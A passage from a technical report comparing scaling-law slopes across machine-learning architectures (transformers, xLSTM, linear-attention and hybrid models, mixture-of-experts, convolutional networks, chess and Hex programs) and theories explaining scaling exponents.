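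Small modifications of the transformer kept most of this slope. A version with a gated feed-forward network had a slope of 0.49, and one with a richer output layer had a slope of 0.43. The slope was 0.32 for both lightweight convolutions, which combine each token with a limited number of neighbours, and the MLP-Mixer, which mixes information across positions without attention. It was 0.25 for Performer, which approximates attention using compute that grows only linearly with text length, and 0.08 for ALBERT, which uses the same parameters in every layer.

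These slopes are not scaling exponents, because the fit subtracts no irreducible loss, and some are hard to reproduce. A line through the five transformer runs in the paper's main results matches the published slope of 0.54, but a line through the four Performer runs gives 0.49 instead of the published 0.25. The published slopes may draw on additional runs with other settings. The losses are better evidence. Performer trailed the transformer by 0.41 at the smallest size and by 0.55 at the largest size it reached. Lightweight convolutions almost matched the transformer at the smallest size, trailing by only 0.03, but ended 0.26 behind.

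The best design also changed with size. The Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, reached a loss of 1.56 with two-thirds of the compute the standard transformer used to reach 1.61. The largest Switch model did worse than the next-largest. Tay and colleagues attribute this to a poor choice of dimensions at that size and warn against relying heavily on that result. Without that run, the slope of the listed Switch results rises from 0.36 to 0.50.

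None of these results follows a compute-optimal frontier, because training a small model and a large one for the same number of updates leaves them at very different distances from their most efficient stopping points. The shared learning-rate schedule also came from work on transformers, so some of the alternatives might have done better with their own settings, though tuning seems very unlikely to fix ALBERT's poor results.

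### A recurrent model that beats the transformer

xLSTM, a revised LSTM, has been studied far more carefully. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* reports 672 training runs, 292 of transformers and 380 of xLSTMs, with 80 million to 7 billion parameters and 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. The compute budgets range from 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP, a factor of about 30,000. The smallest budget exceeds the largest in Gundlach and colleagues' experiment.

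This version of xLSTM replaces the list of stored numbers in an ordinary LSTM with a matrix for each of several parallel heads. The update is simple enough that the model can process blocks of text in parallel during training. Feed-forward networks like those in a transformer sit between the recurrent layers. The comparison model is a standard Llama 2-style transformer, and both models trained on the same filtered web text in sequences of 8,192 tokens.

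In one part of the study, the team trained models at fixed ratios of tokens to parameters: 22, 44, 110, 220, 550, 1,100 and 2,200. About 22 is the most efficient ratio for training a transformer, but developers often go much higher because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to use. xLSTM had a lower loss than the transformer at every compute budget tested. It also had the lower loss in separate runs that divided a fixed budget differently between model size and data.

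For each ratio the team fitted L = λ·C^(−η), with no irreducible loss:

| Tokens per parameter | Transformer, η | xLSTM, η | xLSTM's η is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.050 | 0.047 | 6 percent |
| 44 | 0.048 | 0.046 | 4 percent |
| 110 | 0.047 | 0.046 | 2 percent |
| 220 | 0.048 | 0.047 | 2 percent |
| 550 | 0.049 | 0.047 | 4 percent |

The transformer has the slightly steeper slope in every row, which could mean that the curves eventually cross and the transformer has the lower loss at some very large budget. Leaving out the irreducible loss can also produce this pattern by itself. If a family follows L = E + A·C^(−α), the slope of its total loss on logarithmic axes is α·(L − E)/L. When two families share the same E and α, this slope is smaller for the one with the lower loss. For example, if E is 1.8 nats and the losses are 2.60 and 2.55 nats, the better family's slope is about 4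 percent smaller. The exponents in the table differ by 2 to 6 percent, so they are compatible with both families having the same α.

Much of xLSTM's lead comes from the compute that transformers use for attention. The study counts every operation, including the comparisons between positions that 6ND leaves out. On a plot against 6ND, the two families would lie much closer together. At a given compute budget, the best xLSTM has more parameters than the best transformer and trains on a similar number of tokens. When the team plotted the loss of these best models against their size, both families fell close to a single line. xLSTM therefore seems to gain mainly because it uses less compute to process the sequence, which leaves more for a bigger model.

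The advantage therefore depends on the length of the text. The team repeated part of the experiment with sequences of 2,048 and 16,384 tokens. As sequences got longer, the best transformer for a given compute budget became considerably smaller and trained on fewer tokens, while the best xLSTM hardly changed in size. xLSTM was ahead at all three lengths, and its lead grew with length. The losses at different lengths are not directly comparable, because the training data for longer sequences included longer documents.

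Maximilian Beck, Sepp Hochreiter and others who ran the study also developed xLSTM, and some of them work at NXAI, a company that builds on it. They took the training recipe for both families from an earlier xLSTM model, which could have put the transformer at a disadvantage. Their transformer's optimal size grew as the 0.575 power of compute, close to the 0.571 that Porian and colleagues had found independently. This makes a seriously flawed baseline unlikely, but there could still be a modest bias in level.

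Even so, a recurrent design leads over a 30,000-fold range of compute, which is strong evidence that recurrence alone does not explain the plain LSTM's poor slope. More plausible causes are the LSTM's small memory and its lack of the transformer's other components, as the quasi-LSTM results already suggested for the latter.

### Linear attention, state space models and hybrids

xLSTM belongs to a larger group of designs whose cost grows in proportion to text length. Linear attention drops the softmax, so the model can add each new key and value to a running summary instead of comparing all pairs of positions. State space models such as Mamba-2 also update a fixed-size state at every token, and in the form S_t = γ_t·S_(t−1) + v_t·k_t^T the two are nearly the same. Here k_t and v_t are the key and value, and γ_t sets how much of the old state survives. Gated DeltaNet, another variant, erases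 what it has stored under a key before it writes the new value.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models*, trained two linear-attention models (TNL and cosFormer2), a linear recurrent network (HGRN2) and a Llama-style transformer. They trained each design at six sizes, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, on up to 300 billion tokens. The exponents, again from fits without an irreducible-loss term, were 0.0798 for the transformer, 0.0768 for TNL, 0.0756 for cosFormer2 and 0.0753 for HGRN2. All three alternatives had lower loss than the transformer within the tested range. Near the top of that range, the fits imply that the transformer would need roughly 1.5 times as much compute to match TNL, 1.2 times as much to match cosFormer2 and 1.7 times as much to match HGRN2.

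These gains shrink as compute grows, but the compute used by attention can explain that. According to Shen and colleagues' operation counts, attention adds a fraction n/(6d) to the transformer's other arithmetic, where n is the text length and d is the model's width. With n fixed at 8,192, attention adds 267 percent in the smallest model, which has a width of 512, and 33 percent in the largest, which has a width of 4,096. A design that avoids this extra arithmetic therefore saves a much larger share of compute in small models than in large ones, even if it learns exactly as well per token as a transformer. The same effect would change the slope in the xLSTM comparison. If developers lengthen the text as they widen their models, the saving need not shrink.

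The missing floor matters here as well. Subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.8 nats from the fitted curves gives HGRN2 a slightly higher exponent than the transformer, and the order changes at a floor of about 1.5 nats. The study also used one learning rate for every size and design. It shows that these designs scale at nearly the same rate as the transformer, and it can't settle which slope is steeper. (All three were much worse than the transformer at retrieving a fact from a long text.)

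Many developers now mix the two kinds of layer. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, made one of the cleanest comparisons at the Allen Institute for AI. They trained a transformer, a pure Gated DeltaNet model, and a hybrid with three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. The models had between 60 million and 1 billion parameters and trained on 10 to 160 tokens per parameter, with the same data and optimizer settings for all three. For each design they fitted

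L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

If compute is proportional to N·D and the developer splits it optimally between N and D, the reducible loss falls as a power of compute, with exponent αβ/(α + β). The fitted values imply exponents of 0.115 for the transformer, 0.111 for the hybrid and 0.101 for pure Gated DeltaNet. The uncertainty is too large to tell these apart, so Merrill and colleagues fixed α and β at 0.22 for all three designs and fitted only the other constants. The data coefficient B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, with confidence intervals that do not overlap. Where data is the bottleneck, the hybrid would need about 1.8 times fewer tokens than the transformer to reach the same loss. Fixing the exponents makes the difference in level easier to measure, but it assumes that the slopes are equal rather than testing whether they are.

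In the paper's projections, the hybrid's compute savings nevertheless grow with scale. The hybrid has a slightly lower exponent, so its savings can grow only because the unconstrained fit also gives it a lower floor E. The evidence that the floors differ is weak. At 10^22 FLOP the projected loss is 2.267 for the hybrid and 2.308 for the transformer, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.14 to +0.06.

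Two much larger runs support the hybrid's advantage in level. The team trained a hybrid with 7 billion parameters on about 6 trillion tokens, using roughly 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and compared it with Olmo 3, a similar transformer. The hybrid reached the same loss on web text with 35 percent fewer tokens, making it about 1.5 times as token-efficient. The fits from the small models predicted the final losses of both models to within 0.3 percent. They were less accurate for a transformer with 32 billion parameters, which reached a loss of 2.02 instead of the predicted 2.05.

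Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, found no visible difference in ordinary loss between full attention and six hybrids. In the hybrids, every second layer was Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet, Lightning (a linear attention) or attention restricted to a window of 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens. At equal size and equal training data, the fitted curves of all seven designs overlapped. Plotted against FLOP, the hybrids would do better, since they do less attention arithmetic on sequences of 16,000 tokens. On a measure of how well the models use distant text, the hybrids differed a lot early in training, and those with large windows lagged. These gaps narrowed as training went on and the designs ended up nearly equal, so a short experiment could have wrongly suggested a lasting difference.

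The best ratio of linear-attention to softmax layers may also depend on scale. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) fits loss against FLOP for models with different ratios. The hybrids consistently outperformed pure softmax attention, and a ratio of seven to one did well at high budgets. *Complex KDA* (2026), which studies a recurrent layer related to Gated DeltaNet, instead found that the advantage of recurrent and hybrid models over the transformer shrank when small models trained on far more data than is efficient. The fitted exponents didn't clearly show this decline, and using a lower irreducible loss from another study reduced the fitted data exponents. Small differences between such exponents are therefore a poor guide to performance outside the tested range.

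### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model keeps attention but replaces each large feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts. A router sends each token to only a few of them, so the model can store far more parameters than it uses for any one token. Its compute depends on the parameters it uses for each token, called active parameters, while its capacity depends partly on the total. An ordinary transformer uses all its parameters for every token and is called dense.

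A scaling law with one number for model size does not describe a mixture-of-experts model. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) uses five factors, including the active size, the number of active experts and the share of experts that every token passes through. These factors interact, and increasing one does not always improve performance. Finding the best performance at each compute budget therefore requires searching many more settings for mixture-of-experts models than for dense models.

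In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues took a constant gain of 2 from earlier work. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) instead finds that the gain increases with compute. It measures efficiency leverage, the compute a dense model needs divided by the compute a mixture-of-experts model needs for the same loss. With the other settings held fixed, and R standing for the inverse of the share of experts that are active, the fitted relationship has roughly the form

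leverage ∝ R^(a + d·log C)

where d is positive. With natural logarithms this equals R^a · C^(d·log R), which is a power of compute. Two power laws with a shared floor and different exponents produce a gain of exactly this form. If the law holds, a mixture-of-experts model with a fixed share of active experts has a steeper slope than a dense one, and the difference is larger the fewer experts are active.

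The support for this is reasonably good, since a fit using only configurations with a leverage below 6 predicted the results for those above 6. But the fitted formula allows the gain to grow indefinitely, and the benefit of adding inactive parameters might level off. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that in some regimes adding experts mainly changes the constants rather than the exponents. Both positions could be right for different ranges of compute and sparsity.

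### How large are the differences?

A difference in exponents is easier to judge when expressed as a change in compute-equivalent gain. The last column of the table gives the factor by which each design's gain relative to the transformer changes when compute rises tenfold, assuming a shared floor.

| Design and study | Compute range (FLOP) | Exponent minus transformer's | Level against transformer | Change in gain per tenfold compute |
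|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLSTM (*xLSTM Scaling Laws*) | 3 × 10^18 to 9 × 10^22 | −0.001 to −0.003 | Lower loss at every budget | 0.86 to 0.95 |
| Linear attention, TNL (Shen and colleagues) | Up to about 10^22 | −0.003 | Gain of about 1.5 | 0.91 |
| Linear attention, cosFormer2 (Shen and colleagues) | Up to about 10^22 | −0.004 | Gain of about 1.2 | 0.88 |
| Linear recurrent network, HGRN2 (Shen and colleagues) | Up to about 10^22 | −0.005 | Gain of about 1.7 | 0.87 |
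| Gated DeltaNet (Merrill and colleagues) | 2 × 10^17 to 10^21 | −0.014 | Lower loss in the fitted range | 0.73 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid (Merrill and colleagues) | 2 × 10^17 to 10^21 | −0.004 | Gain of about 1.5 in the 7-billion-parameter run | 0.92 |
| Mamba-2 and other hybrids (Qiao and colleagues) | 10^17 to 3 × 10^20 | None visible | Same loss per token | About 1 |
| Mixture of experts (*Towards Greater Leverage*) | Predictions up to 10^22 | Positive, if the law holds | Above 6 in some configurations | Above 1 |

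Most of the recurrent and hybrid designs lose 5 to 14 percent of their gain with each tenfold increase in compute. The missing floors and attention's falling compute requirements could account for much of this decline. By comparison, the transformer's gain over the plain LSTM grows by about 90 percent with each tenfold increase. Pure Gated DeltaNet has the largest estimated decline, but its exponent is among the least certain.

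These slopes are similar partly because of selection. Teams that can afford hundreds of runs use them on designs that have already shown promise, and these usually keep the transformer's feed-forward networks, normalisation and residual connections. Slopes vary more in a less selected group, such as one that includes Performer and the lightweight convolutions. A new design picked at random could easily have a worse slope than the transformer. A design with a much better slope would be easy to miss if it performed poorly at small scale, because few teams would pay to train it at a larger one.

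## What happens in image recognition and board games?

In image recognition, the transformer's advantage over older convolutional networks shrank each time researchers made the comparison fairer, and had nearly disappeared by 2023. In chess, the switch to a neural network produced a jump equal to about a year of ordinary progress. The competing algorithms in these fields have less in common than most of the language models compared so far, so they are a harder test of whether one curve still fits when the method changes.

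### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, so every layer works on neighbouring pixels and treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears. A vision transformer has almost none of this built in. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut each image into square patches, turned each patch into a vector and fed the sequence to a standard transformer, which had to learn from the data how the patches fit together.

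"An Image is Worth 16x16 Words" compared transformers with ResNets, the standard convolutional networks of the time. The models were pretrained on ImageNet (1.3 million labelled photographs), a larger version with 14 million, or JFT-300M, a Google collection of 303 million. Each model was then trained briefly on ImageNet and tested for accuracy, the share of test images for which its first guess was right. The transformers did worse than the ResNets after pretraining on ImageNet alone, but better after pretraining on the larger collections. On a 9-million-image sample of JFT, a small transformer did much worse than a ResNet that used similar compute, but it did better on samples of 90 million images or more.

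The two families cross here, but along an axis of data rather than compute. A convolutional network starts with useful assumptions about images, while a transformer needs many examples to learn the same things. To compare compute, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used the full JFT-300M, so that a shortage of data would not hold any model back. They found that vision transformers needed 2 to 4 times less compute than ResNets for the same average accuracy on five datasets. Interpolating between their ResNet results gives the gain for ImageNet alone:

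| Vision transformer | Training compute (10^18 FLOP) | ImageNet accuracy | Compute a ResNet needs (10^18 FLOP) | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 55 | 80.7% | 98 | 1.8 |
| ViT-L/32 | 196 | 84.4% | 450 | 2.3 |
| ViT-L/16, 7 passes through the data | 783 | 86.3% | 1,820 | 2.3 |
| ViT-L/16, 14 passes | 1,567 | 87.1% | 3,100 | 2.0 |

The gain stays close to 2 over a nearly thirtyfold range of compute, as it would if the curves were parallel. These figures come from only seven ResNets, so a small difference in slope could easily go unnoticed.

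In the same experiment, one gain clearly depended on scale. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained hybrids, in which a convolutional network processes the image before a transformer does. By the same interpolation, the hybrid trained with the least compute had a gain of about 2.7 over the pure transformer. At 16 times that compute, the gain was about 1.

### A better baseline

The vision transformer's compute advantage depended heavily on which convolutional network researchers compared it with. BiT-L, a large ResNet from earlier work, reached 87.5 percent accuracy on ImageNet after 9,900 core-days on Google's TPUv3 chips. A vision transformer reached 87.8 percent after 680 core-days, about one-fifteenth as many. Dosovitskiy and colleagues warned that training schedules and optimizers also affect such figures. In their controlled study, which trained both families with largely the same settings,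 the advantage was only a factor of 2 to 4.

Even there, the ResNets were close to a 2016 design. A newer convolutional family, NFNet, appeared at about the same time as the vision transformer. *CoAtNet* (2021) reports that an NFNet reached 89.2 percent after pretraining on JFT-300M for 1,860 TPUv3 core-days. The largest vision transformer in the 2020 paper had needed 2,500 core-days on the same collection to reach 88.6 percent. CoAtNet itself mixes convolution with attention, and one version almost matched the NFNet in half the core-days. On a smaller scale, *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) found that convolutional networks pretrained on about 14 million images matched or outperformed Swin transformers of similar size.

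Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, extended the comparison to much larger budgets. They trained NFNets on about 4 billion labelled images, using 400 to 110,000 TPUv4 core-hours. They left the architecture unchanged and tuned mainly the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. As compute grew, the loss on unseen images fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes. They then estimated how long published vision transformers would take to train on the same type of chip and compared their best model with them.

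| Model | Family | ImageNet accuracy | Pretraining (TPUv4 core-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 90.3% | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 90.2% | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 90.3% | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 90.45% | 280,000 |

The NFNet reached 90.4 percent after a change to its final training on ImageNet. The remaining differences are too small to favour either family. NFNets run especially well on TPUv4 chips, and on TPUv3 the ranking by time would slightly reverse, with about 250,000 core-hours for the NFNet against 210,000 and 230,000 for the two transformers that used the least compute. The models also trained on different versions of the JFT collection. All the transformers in the table are at the high-compute end of the range, so the result is good evidence of how well the models perform at that scale but weak evidence of how quickly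 performance improves with compute.

The transformer's estimated gain fell from about 15 to between 2 and 4, and then to about 1, mostly because researchers compared it with better convolutional networks. Smith and colleagues point out that many papers on vision transformers had used the original ResNet as their baseline, and that the strongest transformers had received far more compute than any convolutional network. The plain LSTM is also an old design that few people have tried to scale. But its estimated gap with the transformer grows with compute, so a better recurrent design would have to steepen the curve as well as shift it. A shift was enough for convolutional networks because their gap with transformers was small and roughly constant.

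### Forty-four times less compute for the same accuracy

Progress within convolutional networks was much larger than any gain from replacing them. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) measured how much compute later designs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that started the wave of interest in deep learning in 2012. The target was 79.1 percent on ImageNet, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's first five guesses. By 2019 the required compute had fallen by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months. Each step came from a convolutional network. GoogLeNet reduced the compute by a factor of 4.3, two ShuffleNets brought the total reduction to 21 and then 25, and EfficientNet brought it to 44.

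The figure is only approximate. When Hernandez and Brown lowered the learning rate smoothly instead of in steps, this change alone often raised a design's measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4, which is as large as the advantage of vision transformers over ResNets in 2020. If AlexNet's developers had stopped training after 62 passes through the data instead of 90, the network would have been almost as accurate and the total gain would have been a factor of 30.

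Measuring against a fixed target also leaves out what happens at other levels of performance. VGG-11, a later network than AlexNet, needed more compute to reach any accuracy that AlexNet could reach, so it was a step backwards by Hernandez and Brown's measure, even though its final accuracy was higher. They also repeated the calculation with the accuracy of a 50-layer ResNet as the target, and found a tenfold gain with a halving time of 17 months, close to the 16 months for AlexNet. This is some evidence that the pace didn't depend strongly on the target, at least between those two levels.

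Hernandez and Brown think the factor of 44 probably understates overall progress, because it only counts improvements made after AlexNet. Earlier methods might have needed an enormous amount of compute to reach the same accuracy, if they could reach it at all.

### Separating algorithms from compute

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used published results instead of retraining old networks. Their statistical model predicts ImageNet accuracy from the training compute, the number of training images and the year of publication. For accurate models, it is approximately

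error ≈ A(t)/C^α + B(t)/D^β

where C is compute, D is the number of images, and A(t) and B(t) fall exponentially with the year t. The decline in A is the statistical model's version of algorithms that make better use of compute. If log A falls by g each year, algorithms double effective compute every α·ln 2/g years. The central estimates, α = 0.154 and g = 0.159, give about eight months. Refitting the model to many resampled versions of the data gave an average of nine months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

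One way to divide up the total improvement is to imagine changing the compute, data and year, which stands in for algorithms, one at a time from those of an old network to those of a new one. The share credited to each depends on the order, so the shares are averaged over all orders. Between AlexNet and the largest vision transformer of 2020, algorithms and compute each accounted for 44 percent of the improvement, and data for 12 percent. Algorithms mattered more in earlier comparisons and compute in later ones.

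This calculation uses the same exponent α for every year and architecture, so it assumes parallel curves. It can estimate how far algorithms shifted the curve, but not whether its slope changed. Ho and colleagues applied similar methods to language models and did test changing exponents.

In image recognition, too, the measured rate of progress depends on the accuracy target. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the compute needed for 60 percent accuracy halved every 7.7 months. The estimated halving time was 5.4 months for 84 percent and only 0.7 months for 88 percent, which was close to the best results then available. Most of this tenfold variation comes from the step from 84 to 88 percent, where old designs may not reach the target with any amount of compute.

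Erdil and Besiroglu also mention an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy gave a miniature vision transformer only as much compute as a convolutional network from 1989 had used. The transformer performed poorly. The performance curves of transformers and convolutional networks may therefore cross at compute budgets far below those in the modern comparisons, although the 1989 task also had very little data.

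### Chess programs on equal hardware

The usual measure of playing strength is the Elo rating, which depends on results against other players. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, with draws counted as half a win. A chess program looks ahead through possible moves, then uses an evaluation function to judge the positions it reaches. Until 2020, the evaluation function in Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, was a set of rules that chess experts wrote by hand and developers tuned in test games. Such a program uses very little training compute in the usual sense. Most chess comparisons use playing compute, which is the amount the program uses to choose each move.

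*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* measured how Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016, weakens when it can examine fewer positions. The paper matched the program against a copy with half the thinking time, then kept halving the time, for twelve halvings in all.

| Positions examined per move | Elo rating | Average gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 68,300 | 1903 to 2802 | 225 |
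| 68,300 to 1.09 million | 2802 to 3205 | 101 |
| 1.09 million to 17.5 million | 3205 to 3302 | 24 |

The gain per doubling varies a lot between steps, but the overall curve clearly flattens. For Houdini 3, a program from 2013, each doubling still added at least 70 points up to about 4 million positions per move. Stockfish 8's gain fell below 70 points at around 1 million, so how soon returns diminish depends on the program.

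*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compared versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much compute during play to match the newer one. Affordable processors became about eight times faster over the same period, which would have closed 30 to 50 percent of the rating gap, depending on how one measures it. The test used only fast games. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a different estimate, covering a longer period, in which hardware mattered about twice as much as software.

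Going in the other direction, a modern program can play on old hardware. Stockfish 8 would have matched the world champion Garry Kasparov on an ordinary PC of 1997, while the PC programs of the time didn't reach that level until about 2006. But *Measuring hardware overhang*, an earlier version of this experiment, found that the advantage shrinks on computers as slow as those of the late 1980s. Some of the progress in chess software therefore only pays off with enough compute. Paul Christiano had raised this possibility in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*

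### A small jump in 2020

In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network, trained on evaluations of millions of positions, as an alternative to the hand-written evaluation. Users could choose either one for the program's search, and at first the network was off by default. According to Copeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, the program examined only half as many positions per second with the network. It was still much stronger. Stockfish's *introducing nnue evaluation* reports two large tests on equal hardware:

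| Test | Games | Neural version won | Hand-written version won | Drawn | Elo advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One processor thread, 10 seconds plus 0.1 per move | 60,000 | 24,193 | 8,543 | 27,264 | 93 |
| Eight threads, 20 seconds plus 0.2 per move | 40,000 | 12,756 | 2,677 | 24,567 | 89 |

When Stockfish's developers released Stockfish 12, they called the improvement a jump in strength. They estimate that Stockfish gained at least 400 points between 2016 and 2021, or about 80 a year, so the jump was worth a little over a year of progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes fairly regular progress since 1951. One widely used rating list jumps in 2008, but similar lists don't, so that jump may come from the list itself.

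Whether the switch to the neural version also put a kink in the curve depends on the measure. The second test used up to 16 times as much playing compute as the first, but the neural version's Elo advantage hardly changed, which suggests that the two curves are parallel in Elo. However, the share of draws rose from 45 to 61 percent, and draws narrow rating gaps. Among decisive games, the neural version won 74 percent in the first test and 83 percent in the second. The advantage might also grow when measured in compute. On the Stockfish 8 curve, gaining 90 Elo points takes about 1.3 times the compute at the low end and about 13 times at the high end, where extra compute improves play very little.

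Programs that rely more heavily on neural networks are at a clearer disadvantage when they have little compute. *Measuring hardware overhang* tested Leela Chess Zero, whose larger network needs far more computation for each position. On a slow 1990s processor, Leela needed about twice the compute of Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000, although programs of this kind can beat hand-written ones on modern hardware. The performance curves probably cross somewhere in between. Hardware explains part of the difference, since large networks run much better on graphics chips than on ordinary processors.

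### Training compute in Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) is a better guide to curves that use training compute. Jones studied Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, a method that starts from random play and learns only from games against itself. The boards ranged from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and the networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved 2,800 versions of the networks during training, had them play each other, and selected the strongest at each amount of compute.

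On boards of every size, performance stayed flat at first, then rose at the same rate, about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training compute, and levelled off at perfect play. Adding one row and one column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by 7, and results on small boards predicted those on larger ones. The curves were smooth, although Jones had wondered whether performance would jump when a network found some key idea.

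When Elo rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, playing strength follows a power law. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains that a player's Elo rating is proportional to the logarithm of their playing strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. If Elo rises 500 points with each tenfold increase in compute, strength grows as C^1.25, where C is compute. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) describes the same kind of relationship in chess and Go as a departure from the usual power law, because exponentially more compute brings only linear gains in performance. The two descriptions differ mainly in the units they use for performance.

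Jones used the same learning method throughout, so his result supports a smooth family frontier, not a smooth envelope. It also may not hold for other games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found similar regularities in Connect Four and Pentago, but the well-known AlphaZero systems for chess, shogi and Go fell well below the curve extrapolated from those games. Their networks may have been too small for their compute budgets, or the larger games may follow a different curve.

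Training and playing compute can also replace each other. In Hex, ten times more training compute allowed about 15 times less playing compute at the same strength, until the search had shrunk to a single position. A plot of strength against training compute alone therefore depends on how much the program searches when it plays. Similarly, the test scores of language models that generate long chains of reasoning depend on how much reasoning they do before they answer. The loss on unseen text doesn't, because it measures a model's predictions directly. Loss also avoids the problem with draws and doesn't depend on the strength of an opponent. Researchers therefore can't use the slopes from games as language-model exponents, even where the curves are just as smooth.

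## Why would algorithms share a scaling exponent, or differ in it?

Several theories derive the exponent from the data. If they are right, all algorithms that learn well from the same text should have about the same exponent, and a better design can lower the curve but not steepen it. These theories fit the nearly parallel curves of transformers and most newer language models, but they can explain the plain LSTM's shallower slope only if some part of the LSTM becomes a bottleneck as the model grows.

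### Filling in a surface

An image with 1,000 pixels is a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. Natural images vary in far fewer ways than that, so they lie near a surface, or manifold, with a much smaller number of dimensions, d. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, assume that a network learns a smooth function on this surface and fills the gaps between its training examples. The exponent follows in three steps:

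- With D examples spread over the surface, the distance from a new point to the nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d). Halving it takes 2^d times as much data.
- If the network fills the gaps with flat pieces, its error at a new point is proportional to the square of that distance.
- Near its minimum, the loss grows as the square of the error, and so as the fourth power of the distance.

The result is

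L − E ∝ D^(−4/d)

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, had already obtained an exponent of 4/d for the number of parameters, since a larger network can divide the surface into more pieces. If the exponents for parameters and data are both 4/d, the best split between model size and data gives a compute exponent of 2/d. A compute exponent of 0.10 then corresponds to 20 dimensions, and 0.05 to 40.

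None of these steps depends on the architecture. A network that uses its parameters wastefully needs more of them for each piece, which raises the curve without changing the exponent. But a learner that fills the gaps more crudely, with one constant value per piece, would have only half the exponent. The exponent could also differ because d is the dimension of the surface as the trained network represents it, and two networks may represent the same data differently. Bahri and colleagues found that the exponent rose with a network's width up to a critical width, and that networks that learned their own features scaled noticeably better than networks with random ones.

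On artificial data with a known number of dimensions, d, the exponents closely matched 4/d. The match was less clear on real images. Merging the 100 classes of an image collection into broader ones left the exponent unchanged, while adding noise to the images changed it, so the exponent seems to depend more on the inputs than on the task.

### Learning the most useful skills first

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, start from a different picture. They suppose that predicting text takes a very large number of separate skills or facts, which they call quanta, and that a model either has a given one or doesn't. Some are useful all the time and others almost never. If skill number k helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^(−(α+1)), and a model learns the most useful skills first, then a model with n skills still loses out on all the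 rarer ones. Adding up their shares gives

L − E ∝ n^(−α)

The number of skills depends on the resources. If each one takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model size N, and the reducible loss falls as N^(−α). If the model needs a fixed number of examples of each skill, the rarest skill it can learn is the one that appears just often enough in D examples. That makes n proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), so

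L − E ∝ D^(−α/(α+1))

With the best split between model size and data, the exponent for compute is α/(α+2).

The text determines the frequencies, so any learner that picks up skills in this order has the same exponents. A learner that needs twice as many parameters or examples per skill has a higher curve with the same slope. The theory also explains how abrupt learning can produce a smooth curve. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 artificial puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. The networks learned each puzzle suddenly, but the average loss fell smoothly.

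The evidence from real language is much weaker. In Pythia, a family of transformers from the research group EleutherAI, loss fell as model size grew, with an exponent of 0.083, which implies that skill frequencies fall with an exponent of −1.083. To check this, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 correct predictions by the smallest model and grouped those that depended on similar parameters, as a rough stand-in for skills. The group sizes fell with an exponent of −1.24, with an estimated uncertainty of 0.2 or more. An exponent of −1.24 would imply a scaling exponent of 0.24, almost three times the measured 0.083. This test is too rough to detect a difference like the one between LSTMs and transformers. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the one for training steps.

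### An exponent calculated from text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) calculates scaling exponents from two measured properties of a body of text. One is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance n between them, modeled as n^(−β). The other is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable with more preceding text. Given n preceding tokens, the gap between the remaining uncertainty and its limit shrinks as n^(−γ).

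A sample of D tokens measures correlations with an error of about D^(−1/2). A model can therefore learn to use a token n places back only if n^(−β) exceeds that error, which sets a horizon of D^(1/(2β)) tokens. Putting the horizon into the formula for the remaining uncertainty gives

L − E ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

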